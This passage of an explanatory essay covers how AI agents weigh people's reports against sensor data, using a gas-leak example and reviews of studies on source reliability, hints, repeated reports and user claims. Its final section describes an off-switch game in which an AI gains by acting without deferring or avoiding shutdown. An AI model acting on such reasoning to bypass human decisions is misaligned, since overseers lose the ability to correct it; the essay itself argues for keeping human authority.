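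The Mars test shows how to handle false sightings, but not false reports that nothing is there. The astronaut never overlooked a specimen in the rover's view, so the rover could safely accept a statement such as "no calcite is in the rover's view". In the compressor room, the operator's "no leak" is the same kind of statement, and the main danger is that the operator has overlooked something.

### Vague words and overconfident readings

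Even a person who sees perfectly well can leave a robot uncertain, because words are vague. In *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations*, Sitdhipol, Sukprasongdee and colleagues (2025) asked 56 online workers whether phrases such as "in front of" fitted marked spots on city maps. A neural network learned from the answers how probable each phrase is at each spot. For a building with several entrances, it learned that "in front of" could mean in front of any of them.

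They then used the network in 150 simulated searches for a suspicious bag. A person watched security cameras and typed messages in their own words, and a language model extracted the phrases. The average search took 1,054 steps with both the messages and the robot's camera, 2,021 with the camera alone, 1,804 with the messages alone and 8,411 with neither. The messages were useful even though about a third contained typing errors.

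However, the map showed the person exactly where the bag was whenever a security camera covered it. The test therefore measured the effect of vague wording, but not the effect of people misperceiving what they saw. Sitdhipol and colleagues also don't report how many people typed the messages, so it is unclear how well the result would apply to other people.

The robot may also treat a sentence as more precise than it is. Naveen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Sensor*, tested this with sentences such as "I left my backpack on the table". The software must estimate which table the speaker means and where on it the backpack lies. In one version, a general language model supplied both the position and the margin of error. Even when the model was told which table was meant, its typical errors were about five times as large as its margins indicated in familiar scenes and nearly eight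 times in new ones. Naveen and colleagues also trained a separate model to give realistic margins, and its errors roughly matched them.

They fused each version's output with the same camera recordings and measured the probability the robot gave to the object's true position. In the 44 runs where the camera eventually saw the object, the trained model raised this probability to about 43 times its value for a robot that knew nothing (a geometric mean). With the camera alone, the probability was about half that value, and with the three versions based on general models, it was between a sixth and a five-hundredth of it. In these runs, the robot would have done better to ignore the sentences than to use the general models' overconfident readings of them.

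Naveen and colleagues conclude that overconfident language is worse than none, but in the ten runs where the camera never saw the object, all three overconfident versions did better on average than the camera alone. An overconfident reading may be useful when there is no other evidence, though ten runs are too few to be sure. The trained model did well in three trials with a real robot.

The sentences in the main test came from a benchmark that pairs descriptions with objects, so the speaker was never wrong. In the compressor room, the agent may interpret the operator's words imprecisely, and the operator may also have been mistaken about what they saw. The agent has to allow for both, because a good model of how imprecisely it interprets words doesn't correct the operator's mistakes.

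### The same reports under different fusion rules

Human trials are slow, and people differ, so it is hard to collect enough reports to compare fusion rules fairly. Bucci, Acharya and Kam (2013), in *Simulating human decision making for testing soft and hard/soft fusion algorithms*, used simulated decisions for such tests. Simulation can produce any number of reports, but the results favour whichever rule best matches the simulation's assumptions about how people err.

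For the gas leak, we can calculate what each rule would lose on the same 1,000 occasions. The agent knows the correct error rates and stops the plant if its probability of a leak (or its belief, if it uses no prior) is above 0.25.

| What the agent uses | Loss if 10% of occasions are leaks | Loss if 20% are leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Detector and prior, no operator | 220 | 340 |
| Both reports, Bayes' rule | 193 | 340 |
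| Both reports, Dempster's rule with the prior | 193 | 340 |
| Both reports, Dempster's rule without a prior | 277 | 364 |
| Both reports, Yager's rule with the prior | 193 | 376 |

When leaks occur on 10% of occasions, the operator's reports reduce the loss under every rule that uses the prior. Without a prior, the reports increase the loss because the agent stops the plant whenever either source reports a leak, including many occasions when only the operator reports one and is mistaken.

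At a 20% leak rate, the operator's reports no longer change any decision under Bayes' rule, so they bring no benefit. Yager's rule does worse because it keeps the plant running when the operator contradicts an alarm. Trials at different leak rates could therefore rank the rules differently. An apparent advantage of Bayesian fusion could also come from the prior, which Dempster's rule can use equally well.

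### Reports from the public

Outside the laboratory, the hardest part may be finding out who is reporting and how often they err. *A Framework for Fusion of Human Sensor and Physical Sensor Data* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes a system for disasters such as wildfires and oil spills. When its instruments don't cover an area well enough, the system sends volunteers to look for signs such as smoke at a campsite. It uses the Neyman-Pearson test, which doesn't need a prior and detects as many real events as possible within a set limit on the rate of false alarms.

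Tsai and colleagues suggest that disaster managers would typically accept error rates between 1% and 10%. Suppose each volunteer reports smoke 80% of the time when there is some and 10% of the time when there isn't. Four volunteers are enough to keep both false alarms and misses below 10%, if the system raises the alarm when at least two report smoke. To keep both below 1%, the system needs nine volunteers and should raise the alarm when at least four report smoke.

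These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The volunteers register beforehand, promise never to lie and observe independently, and the system already knows their error rates or at least a limit on them. Tsai and colleagues call these assumptions "restrictive but realistic". Registration could filter out anonymous pranksters. But fog could make nine volunteers all miss the same smoke, and then their errors would not be independent.

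Public reports can overstate how widely an earthquake was felt, because people who felt nothing have little reason to report. Suppose 300 of a town's 1,000 residents feel an earthquake, and 20% of them report it, compared with 1% of those who felt nothing. The town sends 60 reports of shaking and seven of no shaking, so about 90% of the reports mention shaking, although only 30% of residents felt any. An agency that knows both reporting rates can divide each count by its rate to recover the true figures of 300 and 700. A nearby seismometer can help reveal the bias, because it records weak shaking as well as strong.

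Pilots' reports of turbulence also need to be corrected for the type of aircraft. The same turbulence shakes a light aircraft more than a large airliner, so two pilots can honestly rate it differently. Anyone comparing their reports with instrument readings therefore needs a separate error rate for each type of aircraft.

### What a search leaves out

All of these searches had a target to find. The messages helped the robot work out where the target was, whereas the operator in the compressor room has to say whether there is a leak at all, and usually there isn't. Someone who has reported "no leak" on several hundred rounds may look less carefully on the next one, and a 15-minute search for a target that is certain to be there can't measure that.

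In a search, a robot misled by a false message can also turn round and keep looking. An agent that wrongly accepts "no leak" and keeps the plant running may not get another chance. Wakayama and Ahmed's method performs better because it recovers from mistakes, so it has less of an advantage when the first mistake does the serious harm.

These tests also give an agent no error rates for an operator with a stake in the decision. Burks and colleagues' participants had no reason to hide the target from the drone, and simulated people have no interests unless someone programs them in.

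Measuring those rates in real emergencies would take a long time. Suppose operators miss 20% of leaks, and the plant wants an 80% chance of confirming that they miss fewer than 30%, the limit for trusting "no leak" after an alarm, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly confirming this if the miss rate is 30%. The plant would need checked records of about 120 leaks, which would take about 1,200 occasions like those in the gas leak example. Staging leaks would be much quicker, but if operators know that a drill can't lead to a stoppage, they have no reason to hide what they see.

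## How language-model agents weigh what people tell them

The robots in those searches weighed messages with formulas their designers wrote. A language-model agent usually has no such formula. It reads the operator's message, the sensor readings and its instructions as one text, and its training determines how much each part affects what it does.

Researchers can measure how much weight a model gives a claim without inspecting its internals. They record the model's answer, add a claim from a named source, and see how much the answer changes. They can then compare the result with fusion theory, under which a claim from a reliable source should change the answer more than the same claim from an unreliable one.

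### Claims from reliable and unreliable sources

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials for *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. In each trial, they asked the model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular news site had given another figure, and asked again. The site's figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Published ratings of the 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable.

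A site's reliability made almost no difference to how far the models moved. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, the models moved further for the more reliable site 51–52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across all trials, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. These correlations could be low partly because the size of a change also depends on the question, but the paired comparison holds the question constant. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to use popularity as a shortcut for trustworthiness.

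Newer and larger models were better at judging the claims themselves. They changed their answers more when the claim was closer to the truth than their first answer, but they were no better at weighing sources. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which is well over a year old, so the result may not hold for current models.

The models had only the user's word for what the site had said, which could be a reason to treat all sites alike. To address this, Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the smaller models that a web search had verified the quotation, or showed it to them as a retrieved snippet. The results were similar.

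Asking a model to rate the source before answering somewhat improved how it weighted sources. The ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones, so the models knew a fair amount about the sites. But the size of their changes had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, so they didn't fully use what they knew. Telling them to combine old and new evidence in a Bayesian way also improved the weighting of sources, but it made them abandon correct answers more often. Asking them to check their first answer before changing it had the opposite effect and helped them keep correct answers.

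### Hints with a stated accuracy

Nobody publishes ratings of operators, but an agent's instructions could include a figure such as "operators miss 20% of leaks". Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested whether models use such figures. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". They ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changed the probability of the suggested answer.

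On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had initially found that answer likely or unlikely, as Bayes' rule requires if the factor is the likelihood ratio. The size of the factor was much harder to justify. In two models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, a dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds by more than seven. In all three models, a dog was about as persuasive as a friend, and a professor was more persuasive than either.

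For a source with a stated accuracy *r*, the correct factor is easy to work out. On a question with four options, the source names the right one with probability *r*. If it errs, it picks evenly among the three wrong ones, so it names any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − *r*)/3. The likelihood ratio of the hint is therefore:

*r* / ((1 − *r*) / 3) = 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At an accuracy of 25%, which is chance, the ratio is 1 and the hint should change nothing. At 95% the ratio is 57. At 5% it is 0.16, so the hint should count against the suggested answer, and at 0% the hint should rule that answer out.

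Guo and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma suggested answers and varied the stated accuracy of the source across nine levels. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. A suggestion should multiply the model's odds on the suggested answer by a factor that is 361 times as large at a stated accuracy of 95% as at 5%. The factor was 4.3 times as large in Qwen and 1.5 times as large in Gemma.

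The models could move away from an answer when a hint ruled it out. A professor's statement that "the answer is not (X)" divided the odds of X by about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But the models did not treat a suggestion from a source that is always wrong as evidence against the suggested answer. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by about 1.6. When the hint appeared in a retrieved passage, an explicit warning not to trust it weakened the effect but did not remove it.

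Training may be responsible. Guo and colleagues trained a small model on a made-up task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. They don't claim to have shown that this happened to Qwen and Gemma.

In the compressor room, an agent with this fault would give almost the same weight to "no leak" from the operator who walks round with a meter as from the one who glances in from the door. However, these models have only two to four billion parameters, and the hints were about quiz questions. A model loses nothing by ignoring a dog's hint about a quiz question, because it can work out the answer better itself. But an operator may have seen something that the agent can't learn any other way.

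### Why one trust score is not enough

The formula 3*r*/(1 − *r*) needs only one number for the source because it assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the more general version. Suppose a source reports *v*, and the agent wants to compare *v* with another possible answer *y*:

likelihood ratio of *v* over *y* = *r* / ((1 − *r*) × ν)

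Here ν (nu) is the chance that the source says *v* when the truth is *y* and the source is wrong. With three equally likely wrong answers, ν is 1/3 and the formula is the same as before.

For example, suppose a compressor can leak at the valve, the flange, the seal or the gauge, and an operator who names the right part 80% of the time says "the flange". If their errors are evenly spread, the report favours the flange over each other part by 12 to 1. But suppose the valve is right next to the flange, and the operator blames the flange in 90% of their errors about leaking valves. The report then favours the flange over the valve by only 4.4 to 1. If they blame the flange in only 5% of their errors about leaking seals, the report favours the flange over the seal by 80 to 1. A confusion matrix captures this difference, which is lost in a single trust score of 80%.

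Kawada and Kellis then measured how twelve language models respond to suggested answers, in more than ten million trials. The models gave too little weight to their initial answers. On arithmetic problems, the log-odds of those answers kept only 20% to 65% of their proper weight after a suggestion. An agent that gave the 10% prior for a leak 40% of its proper weight would act as if the prior were 29%, which is high enough to stop the plant without any alarm. The models gave their initial answers more weight when a suggestion came from a user than when the same value came from a tool.

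The kind of error mattered as well as the rate. Wrong suggestions that resembled a model's own typical mistakes did more harm than random ones at the same rate. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator working out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. If it returns 138, checking the last digit exposes the error, but 137 passes that check. Similarly, an operator's error is most dangerous when the agent would have made it too, for instance if both mistake steam for gas.

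The same suggestions could also help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that always adopts what it is told becomes exactly as accurate as its source, so it improves only if the source was more accurate than it was.

The most worrying result is that models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to judge it still adopted that answer in 93–100% of cases on a set of logic problems. As with the news sites, the models had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. Telling such an agent to check the operator's report may therefore achieve little. It would be safer to run the check as a separate step and have ordinary software act on the result.

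### One observation, several reports

An agent can also give a report too much weight by reading several copies of it. Suppose an operator radios that they smell gas. The shift log quotes the message, a summary repeats the log, and the agent receives all three. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out what the agent should conclude if it knows where each report came from.

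Their model counts each observation once, however many reports pass it on. If a source has been right *c* times and wrong *w* times, and every level of reliability was equally likely at the start, one observation has a likelihood ratio of (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1). For an operator with eight correct reports and two wrong ones, this is 3. The log entry and the summary repeat the same observation, so the ratio stays at 3, while an agent that counted all three reports separately would reach 27. A new, agreeing observation would raise the ratio to 7.5 if it came from the same operator and to 9 if it came from a different operator with the same record. The same operator's second observation adds less because it depends on the same uncertain reliability as the first.

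Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on artificial reports with links showing which report each one was based on. After ordinary training on the correct probabilities, the models still typically shifted their odds by a factor of about three when given eight relays that added no evidence. The researchers then added training that required the same answer whenever two sets of reports contained the same observations. This reduced the shift to a factor of about 1.1, or by 89–91% on a log scale. The models still responded to new observations about as well as before, so they hadn't simply learned to ignore later reports.

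The test supplied the links, but finding them is the difficult part in practice. Once an agent has them, a short program can calculate the exact answer, as Huang and colleagues confirmed for their main test cases. A plant could therefore have its software give each observation an identifier that stays with it through logs and summaries. This wouldn't catch an operator who looks at the detector's display and reports the reading as their own impression.

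Summaries can distort how models weigh evidence even when nothing is repeated. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models either a list of 64 coin tosses or just the totals. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. The old evidence should count as 64 tosses in either form. In nine open models, it counted as between 20 and 53 tosses when listed and between 9 and 151 when summarized. Models with hundreds of billions of parameters were no closer to 64 than small ones. When three of the models first reasoned in writing, they wrote down the totals, and the evidence counted as between 58 and 67 tosses in either form.

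Some of the newest models did much better. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both the summary and the list a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. In a separate test, a source with a stated accuracy reported the coin's chance of heads. Only one of the six open models tested discounted the report from the start and also dropped it once the tosses contradicted it. An agent that keeps notes on its operators may give the summary "missed one leak in five" a different weight from the five log entries behind it, so it should write out the counts and calculate from them.

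### Depending on a partner's eyes

A model can often work out the answer to a quiz question without the hint, but an agent that can't see the compressor room depends on what its teammate reports. Two recent benchmarks based on bomb-defusal games recreate this situation.

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) used a bomb-defusal game in which an "Expert", who has the manual but can't see the bomb, must identify each puzzle from a partner's description and tell the partner what to do. With the same model in both roles, none of the five models tested defused any of ten bombs in real time, while nine of ten human pairs defused at least one. Even with a single puzzle per bomb and the clock paused while the models wrote, the best model succeeded only 39% of the time. Among other weaknesses, the models failed to notice when a partner's description was implausible or ambiguous.

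The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning to save time. The people also had the advantage of talking aloud. Still, failing to notice an implausible description is a serious fault in an agent that relies on descriptions, because the agent should respond to an implausible one by asking a question.

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) divides a similar task among three agents. One cuts the wire but can't see, another sees the bomb but can't hear, and the third holds the manual but can communicate only by gestures. Success rates for seven models ranged from 20% to 86% of episodes. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 90% of the puzzles when one agent had all the information and controls, but only 41% as a team of three. About 60% of the teams' failures came from communication, for example when the sender and receiver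 understood a gesture differently. In other episodes, the agent with the cutters had a correct instruction but kept asking until time ran out, or cut a wire before anyone had worked out the answer.

Customer support poses a milder version of the problem, since the customer has the faulty phone and the agent must rely on what they report about it. In Barres and Dong's *τ²-Bench* (2025), agents did significantly worse on telecom problems when they had to guide a simulated user than when they could operate everything themselves.

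These tests come closer to a live observation than a quiz does, but they mostly measure whether a description is understood. The partners were other models or simulated users who shared the agent's goal. None of the tests gave the agent both a partner's error rate and a conflicting sensor reading, so they can't show whether an agent would give an operator's reports the right weight.

### User claims that a record contradicts

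The best evidence on current agents comes from a situation where the agent can easily check a user's claim. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied requests such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." When the agent looks up the folder, the record shows one item.

Zhao and colleagues start from the linguistic theory of presupposition. Every request takes some things for granted, and a listener normally goes along with them as long as nobody objects. For an agent, a tool result can serve as the objection. Their look-or-ask standard allows an agent to act only if each claim behind the action meets one of these conditions:

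- The agent has seen that the claim is true.
- The agent has raised the claim as an open question, and the user has confirmed it or authorised the action anyway.
- The agent tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Looking is the better choice when a lookup can settle the claim, and asking is for when none can.

They tested the standard with two sets of 16 tasks. In the first, the user says a record has nothing attached to it, as with the folder. In the second, the user's description fits two records. The table gives one example from each set and the share of runs in which earlier agents carried out the request, averaged over the set's 16 tasks. It includes only agents that acted reliably when nothing was wrong, 27 for the first set and 18 for the second.

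| Request | Acted when the records showed no problem | Acted when a count showed a project or a second reservation |
|---|---|---|
| "Deactivate the account of Maria Gonzalez." | 83% | 67% |
| The same, with "She is not assigned to any project." | 95% | 28% |
| "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva." | 97% | 65% |
| The same, with "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva." | 98% | 78% |

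The extra sentence about projects made the agents more willing to deactivate the account when the sentence was true, but when it was false, the rate of deactivation fell from 67% to 28%. The agents also opened the attached records about three times as often. If they had simply deferred to the user, the sentence would have made them more willing to deactivate the account in both cases.

A claim can have this effect because the agent can compare it with the record. Without a claim, a count of one project doesn't suggest a mistake, since the user may know about the project and want the account closed anyway. If the count contradicts what the user claimed, the user has a false belief and the request may rest on it, so the agent can no longer assume that the user would still want it carried out.

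The sentence "There is only one" had the opposite effect, raising the rate of acting from 65% to 78% even though the count of two contradicted it. Agents opened the second record no more often than before. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents test a claim against the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking unless those records are in view. They haven't isolated the cause, because the two sets of tasks differ in several ways. For example, the reservation in view may still be the right one, whereas the claim about projects is certainly false.

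The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, carried out the request every time the user's claim was true and never acted on a false one. When the user said nothing was attached but a count contradicted this, they opened the attached records in 86–100% of runs. When the user wrongly said there was only one matching record, they read both matching records in every run.

This suggests that operators can make their reports more useful by including claims an agent can check. For example, an agent can compare "No leak, my meter reads zero" with the meter's log, but it has nothing to check if the operator only says "Keep it running."

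### What looking can't settle

The newest models were careful only when something prompted them to be. If a search returned the first matching record without mentioning a second, they acted in 93–100% of runs. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every permitted lookup gives the same results whether there is one matching record or two, any agent must be equally likely to act in both cases before it asks its first question. Likewise, none of the instruments can detect the leak behind the partition, so an agent that has not yet asked a question is equally likely to act whether or not the leak exists.

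Zhao and colleagues also tested this in a customer-service benchmark by adding a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that customer's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Requiring the customer's street in the lookup solved the problem without lowering the task completion rate, provided that users knew their street and gave it truthfully.

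A written instruction was less effective. Zhao and colleagues told the 36 earlier agents to ask whenever a description fitted several records or a record contradicted the user. The instruction cut the rate of acting despite a counted second record from 54% to 9%, but 16 of the agents then seldom acted even when only one record matched, and only seven became properly selective. Agents also rarely met the standard's third condition. When the action could be undone, 11 of the 12 agents that acted despite a counted second record told the user about that record in at most half of those runs.

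An agent in the compressor room can't copy the newest models' behaviour directly, because a gas alarm can be wrong about a leak, whereas a folder's record shows for certain whether the folder is empty. If the agent treated every alarm as proof that the operator was wrong, it would stop the plant each time and gain nothing from the operator's reports.

Asking the user is also less conclusive in the compressor room. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, examined about 19,000 steps in customer-service tasks and found that 89% of the missing information concerned the outside world, such as the state of a booking, and 11% concerned what the user wanted. Users are the authority on what they want, so their answers settle questions about it. A compressor-room operator is reporting on the outside world and can be wrong. Under the look-or-ask standard, the agent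 could ask whether there is a leak, hear "no", and count the claim as resolved, even though operators answer "no" in 20% of leaks.

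## Acting, checking or asking when the report is unverified

An operator's "no" doesn't prove that there is no leak, so the agent must choose whether to act on the evidence it has, run a check, or ask the operator a more useful question. The best choice depends on how harmful each mistake would be and how strongly the agent believes the report.

### Belief and the cost of a mistake

So far the agent has stopped the plant when the probability of a leak was above 0.25, given losses of 1 for a stoppage and 4 for an unattended leak. With any other losses, *C* for a stoppage and *L* for a leak, it should stop the plant when the expected loss from running, *pL*, exceeds *C*:

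*p* > *C* / *L*

After an alarm and a report of "no leak", *p* is 0.18, so at the original costs the plant keeps running.

If a leak cost ten times as much, the threshold would drop to 1/40, or 0.025, and the agent should stop the plant even though the operator is as credible as before. A "no leak" report would justify keeping the plant running after an alarm only if its likelihood ratio were below 1/39, which would require an operator who misses fewer than 2.3% of leaks.

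The operator's report is still evidence, even though it could not change the decision alone. Each independent report of "no leak" would multiply the odds of a leak by 2/9, so three of them would lower the probability of a leak from 0.50 to 0.01, and the plant could keep running.

Higher stakes also change when the operator's report affects the decision. At the original costs, it does so only after an alarm, because when the detector is silent, even a report of "leak" raises the probability of a leak to 0.09, well below the threshold of 0.25. At the tenfold cost, the agent stops the plant after every alarm, whatever the operator says. But 0.09 is now above the threshold, so the agent also stops the plant if the operator reports a leak while the detector is silent.

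An agent that stops the plant despite a "no leak" report should therefore leave its estimate at 0.18. Raising the estimate to be safe would count the stakes twice and make its other decisions worse. For example, keeping visitors out of the room might lose 0.02 but prevent a loss of 1 if there is a leak. That is worth doing at any leak probability above 0.02, so the same estimate of 0.18 can justify keeping visitors out while the compressor keeps running.

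### What a check is worth

The value of information is the expected loss that an answer would save:

value = expected loss of the best action now − expected loss if the agent gets the answer first

Suppose a technician could find out for certain whether there is a leak. If the probability of a leak is 0.18, the agent's best action without the check is to keep the plant running, which has an expected loss of 0.73. With the check, the agent would stop the plant only if there was a leak, which has an expected loss of 0.18. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.55 of a stoppage.

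If half of all operators always say "no leak", the same report leaves the probability of a leak at 0.39. The agent would then stop the plant at a loss of 1, and a check would reduce the expected loss by 0.61, to 0.39. A check reduces the expected loss by a similar amount in both cases, but in the first it does so by catching missed leaks and in the second by avoiding needless stoppages.

A perfect check is worth 3*p* below the threshold and 1 − *p* above it. Its value peaks at 0.75 when *p* is 0.25. The peak is at the threshold, where the agent's two options are equally good, rather than at 0.50, where the agent is least sure about the gas.

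Most checks are imperfect, and an imperfect check is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision. The table compares four options after an alarm and a "no leak" report, using the original costs. It assumes that two-thirds of operators walk round with a meter and miss 5% of leaks, while the rest glance in from the door and miss 50%. For the second look, it uses the earlier figures for how often operators repeat themselves.

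| Next step | Chance of an answer that stops the plant | Probability of a leak after a reassuring answer | Probability of a leak after a worrying answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same operator to look again | 3% | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Ask the operator how they checked | 42% | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Send in a second operator, who reports independently | 23% | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
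| Perfect check | 18% | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |

Asking "Are you sure?" is worth very little, because an operator who missed the leak once will probably miss it again. Asking how they checked takes only a few seconds more and, if they answer honestly, is worth over four times as much.

### Deciding when to question a person

Lore and colleagues apply this idea to a robot that can question a person. The robot asks only when the value of the answer exceeds the burden of getting it, including the demand on the person's attention. They argue that the robot can't just wait for people to volunteer information, because a distracted person may not notice that the sensors have stopped collecting good data.

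In one test by Lore and colleagues, a robot "cop" hunts a moving "robber" through a building. A simulated security guard can see one room at a time, and every five time steps the robot may ask the guard one of 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robber is near the dining table. Comparing single questions is manageable, but there are 256 sequences of two questions and 4,096 of three. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate each question's value from an image of the robot's probability map. For single questions, the network's choice of the best one matched the full calculation's in 91.33% of 1,980 time steps. Most of its errors occurred as the robber moved into a neighbouring room.

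The test shows that a robot can choose questions quickly, but an agent in the compressor room also needs to weigh the cost of asking and the loss an answer would prevent. Lore and colleagues set that cost aside and valued answers by how much they reduced entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Reducing entropy and preventing loss give similar results when the robot only wants to find the robber, but in the gas leak example with the tenfold cost, they disagree about when to ask. The operator's answer removes 0.40 bits of uncertainty after an alarm and less than 0.10 bits when the detector is silent, so an agent that minimised entropy would prefer to ask after an alarm. But the answer can't change the decision after an alarm, so it is worth nothing then, while it is worth 0.28 of a stoppage when the detector is silent.

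### Questions that make a report checkable

If the agent asks the operator what they saw, from where and when, it gets details that it can compare with other records, such as the meter's log. If it asks "Is there a leak?", the operator may just repeat their conclusion.

The time of the operator's observation can change what the agent should do. Suppose the operator left the room 20 minutes before the alarm, and half of the leaks present at an alarm started after that. The operator couldn't have seen those leaks, so they would report "no leak" in 55% of all leaks instead of 20%. The probability of a leak, given the alarm and the report, would then be 0.38, and the agent should stop the plant even though the operator reported no leak and may have made no mistake.

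The agent should ask these questions before it mentions the alarm or another person's report, so that the person answering doesn't just repeat them. Under the look-or-ask standard, it should also look before asking when a lookup can settle the matter. For example, it doesn't need to ask an operator when they left the room if the badge reader recorded the time.

### Buying time

A leak can get worse during a check. Suppose a technician can establish for certain whether there is a leak, but a leak would do a tenth of its damage before they finish. With the probability at 0.18 and the original costs, checking while the plant runs is still better than running it without a check, with an expected loss of 0.25 rather than 0.73. At the tenfold cost, the expected loss from checking rises to 0.91, only slightly below the loss of 1 from stopping the plant immediately. Stopping immediately would then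 be better if the leak did more than about 11% of its damage during the check.

A reversible action can improve on both. Suppose the agent can pause the compressor while it checks, at a cost of 0.2, and that a leak does no damage during the pause. The expected loss is then 0.2 + 0.18 = 0.38 at either leak cost. Pausing is by far the best option at the tenfold leak cost, but at the original cost the agent should check with the compressor running.

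A pause has to be reversible in practice. If restarting the compressor takes a whole shift, pausing it amounts to a stoppage. Pausing can also hide the fault, since a pipe without pressure may stop leaking, so the technician has to test the pipe while there is still gas in the line.

### Who should decide

The agent and the operator may still disagree. One view is that whoever has the deciding observation should make the choice. The other is that a person should keep the final say even when the agent's estimate supports a different choice.

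*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the first view. In its model, an AI system can act, shut itself down, or wait for a person to allow or forbid the action. A 2017 version of the game assumed that the person knew everything the AI knew, and under that assumption the AI never gained by avoiding shutdown. In the 2024 version, the AI and the person each see something that the other doesn't.

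In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The AI has code that is equally likely to be "legacy" code, which works only on 1.0, or "modern" code, which works only on 2.0. Only the AI knows which it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

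| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, agreeing has an average payoff of −1, so they refuse and get 0. On version 2.0, agreeing has an average payoff of +2, so they agree. Each version occurs half the time, so the expected payoff is 1.

Under the best joint policy, the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The four equally likely cases now give 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. The AI gains by not deferring, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

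Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI's observations add no information about the true state beyond what the person already knows, there is an optimal policy in which the AI always waits. If the person's observations are the redundant ones, there is an optimal policy in which the AI never waits. In the compressor room, neither side's observations are redundant as long as the operator hasn't seen the detector's reading and the agent hasn't seen the room.

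Communication changes this. If the AI in the example could say "legacy" or "modern" before the person decided, the person would run only code that worked. The payoff would be 2, more than the 7/4 from acting alone, and the person would make every decision. In general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely decide. Partial communication is less predictable. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the AI one more possible message made it defer less often.

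In the gas leak example, an operator who decided from their own observation alone would have a loss of 250 over 1,000 occasions, compared with 193 for an agent that used both reports. But if the agent told the operator about the alarm and the operator weighed it correctly, the loss would also be 193. Much of the extra loss that seems to come from letting the human decide therefore comes from not sharing information with them.

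The reason for keeping that authority is that the model's assumptions may not hold. It assumes shared goals, a rational person, free feedback and a single round, but an operator may have a stake in the decision, and a leak can continue while the agent waits for an answer. Garber and colleagues also warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it may act against their wishes. For example, the agent may count a stoppage as a loss of 1 when the true loss is 3 because the plant supplies a hospital. The correct threshold would then be 0.75, and the agent would be wrong to stop the plant on an alarm alone, even if its estimate of the gas was good.

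The second view is the safer default when there is time to talk, because the agent can share its evidence and the operator can correct the agent's estimate of how bad each outcome would be. It is weaker when a leak could be catastrophic and the only person present wants to keep the plant running. The plant's managers can prepare for that case by ruling in advance that an alarm always pauses the compressor, even if someone objects. People would still be in charge, but they would make the decision before anyone was under pressure.

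### Reports and instructions

"There's no leak" is a report of fact, so it should change the agent's probability of a leak. "Keep it running" is an instruction, which can change what the agent is allowed to do even if it doesn't change that probability.

An instruction may also be some evidence of whether there is a leak. Suppose operators say "Keep it running" in 90% of cases without a leak and in 40% of cases with one, because some know about a small leak and consider it tolerable. The likelihood ratio is then 0.40 / 0.90, and the probability of a leak given both the alarm and the instruction is 0.31. As evidence, the instruction is too weak to justify keeping the plant running. Whether the agent should obey it depends on the operator's authority to accept that risk.

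Confusing reports with instructions causes errors. An agent that treats a report as an instruction might silence the alarm because the operator said there was no gas. If it treats an instruction to keep running as a report, it might write "no leak" in the shift log, and the next shift would rely on a claim nobody had made. If the agent obeys the instruction, it should record who gave it, leave its estimate at 0.31 and keep looking for gas.

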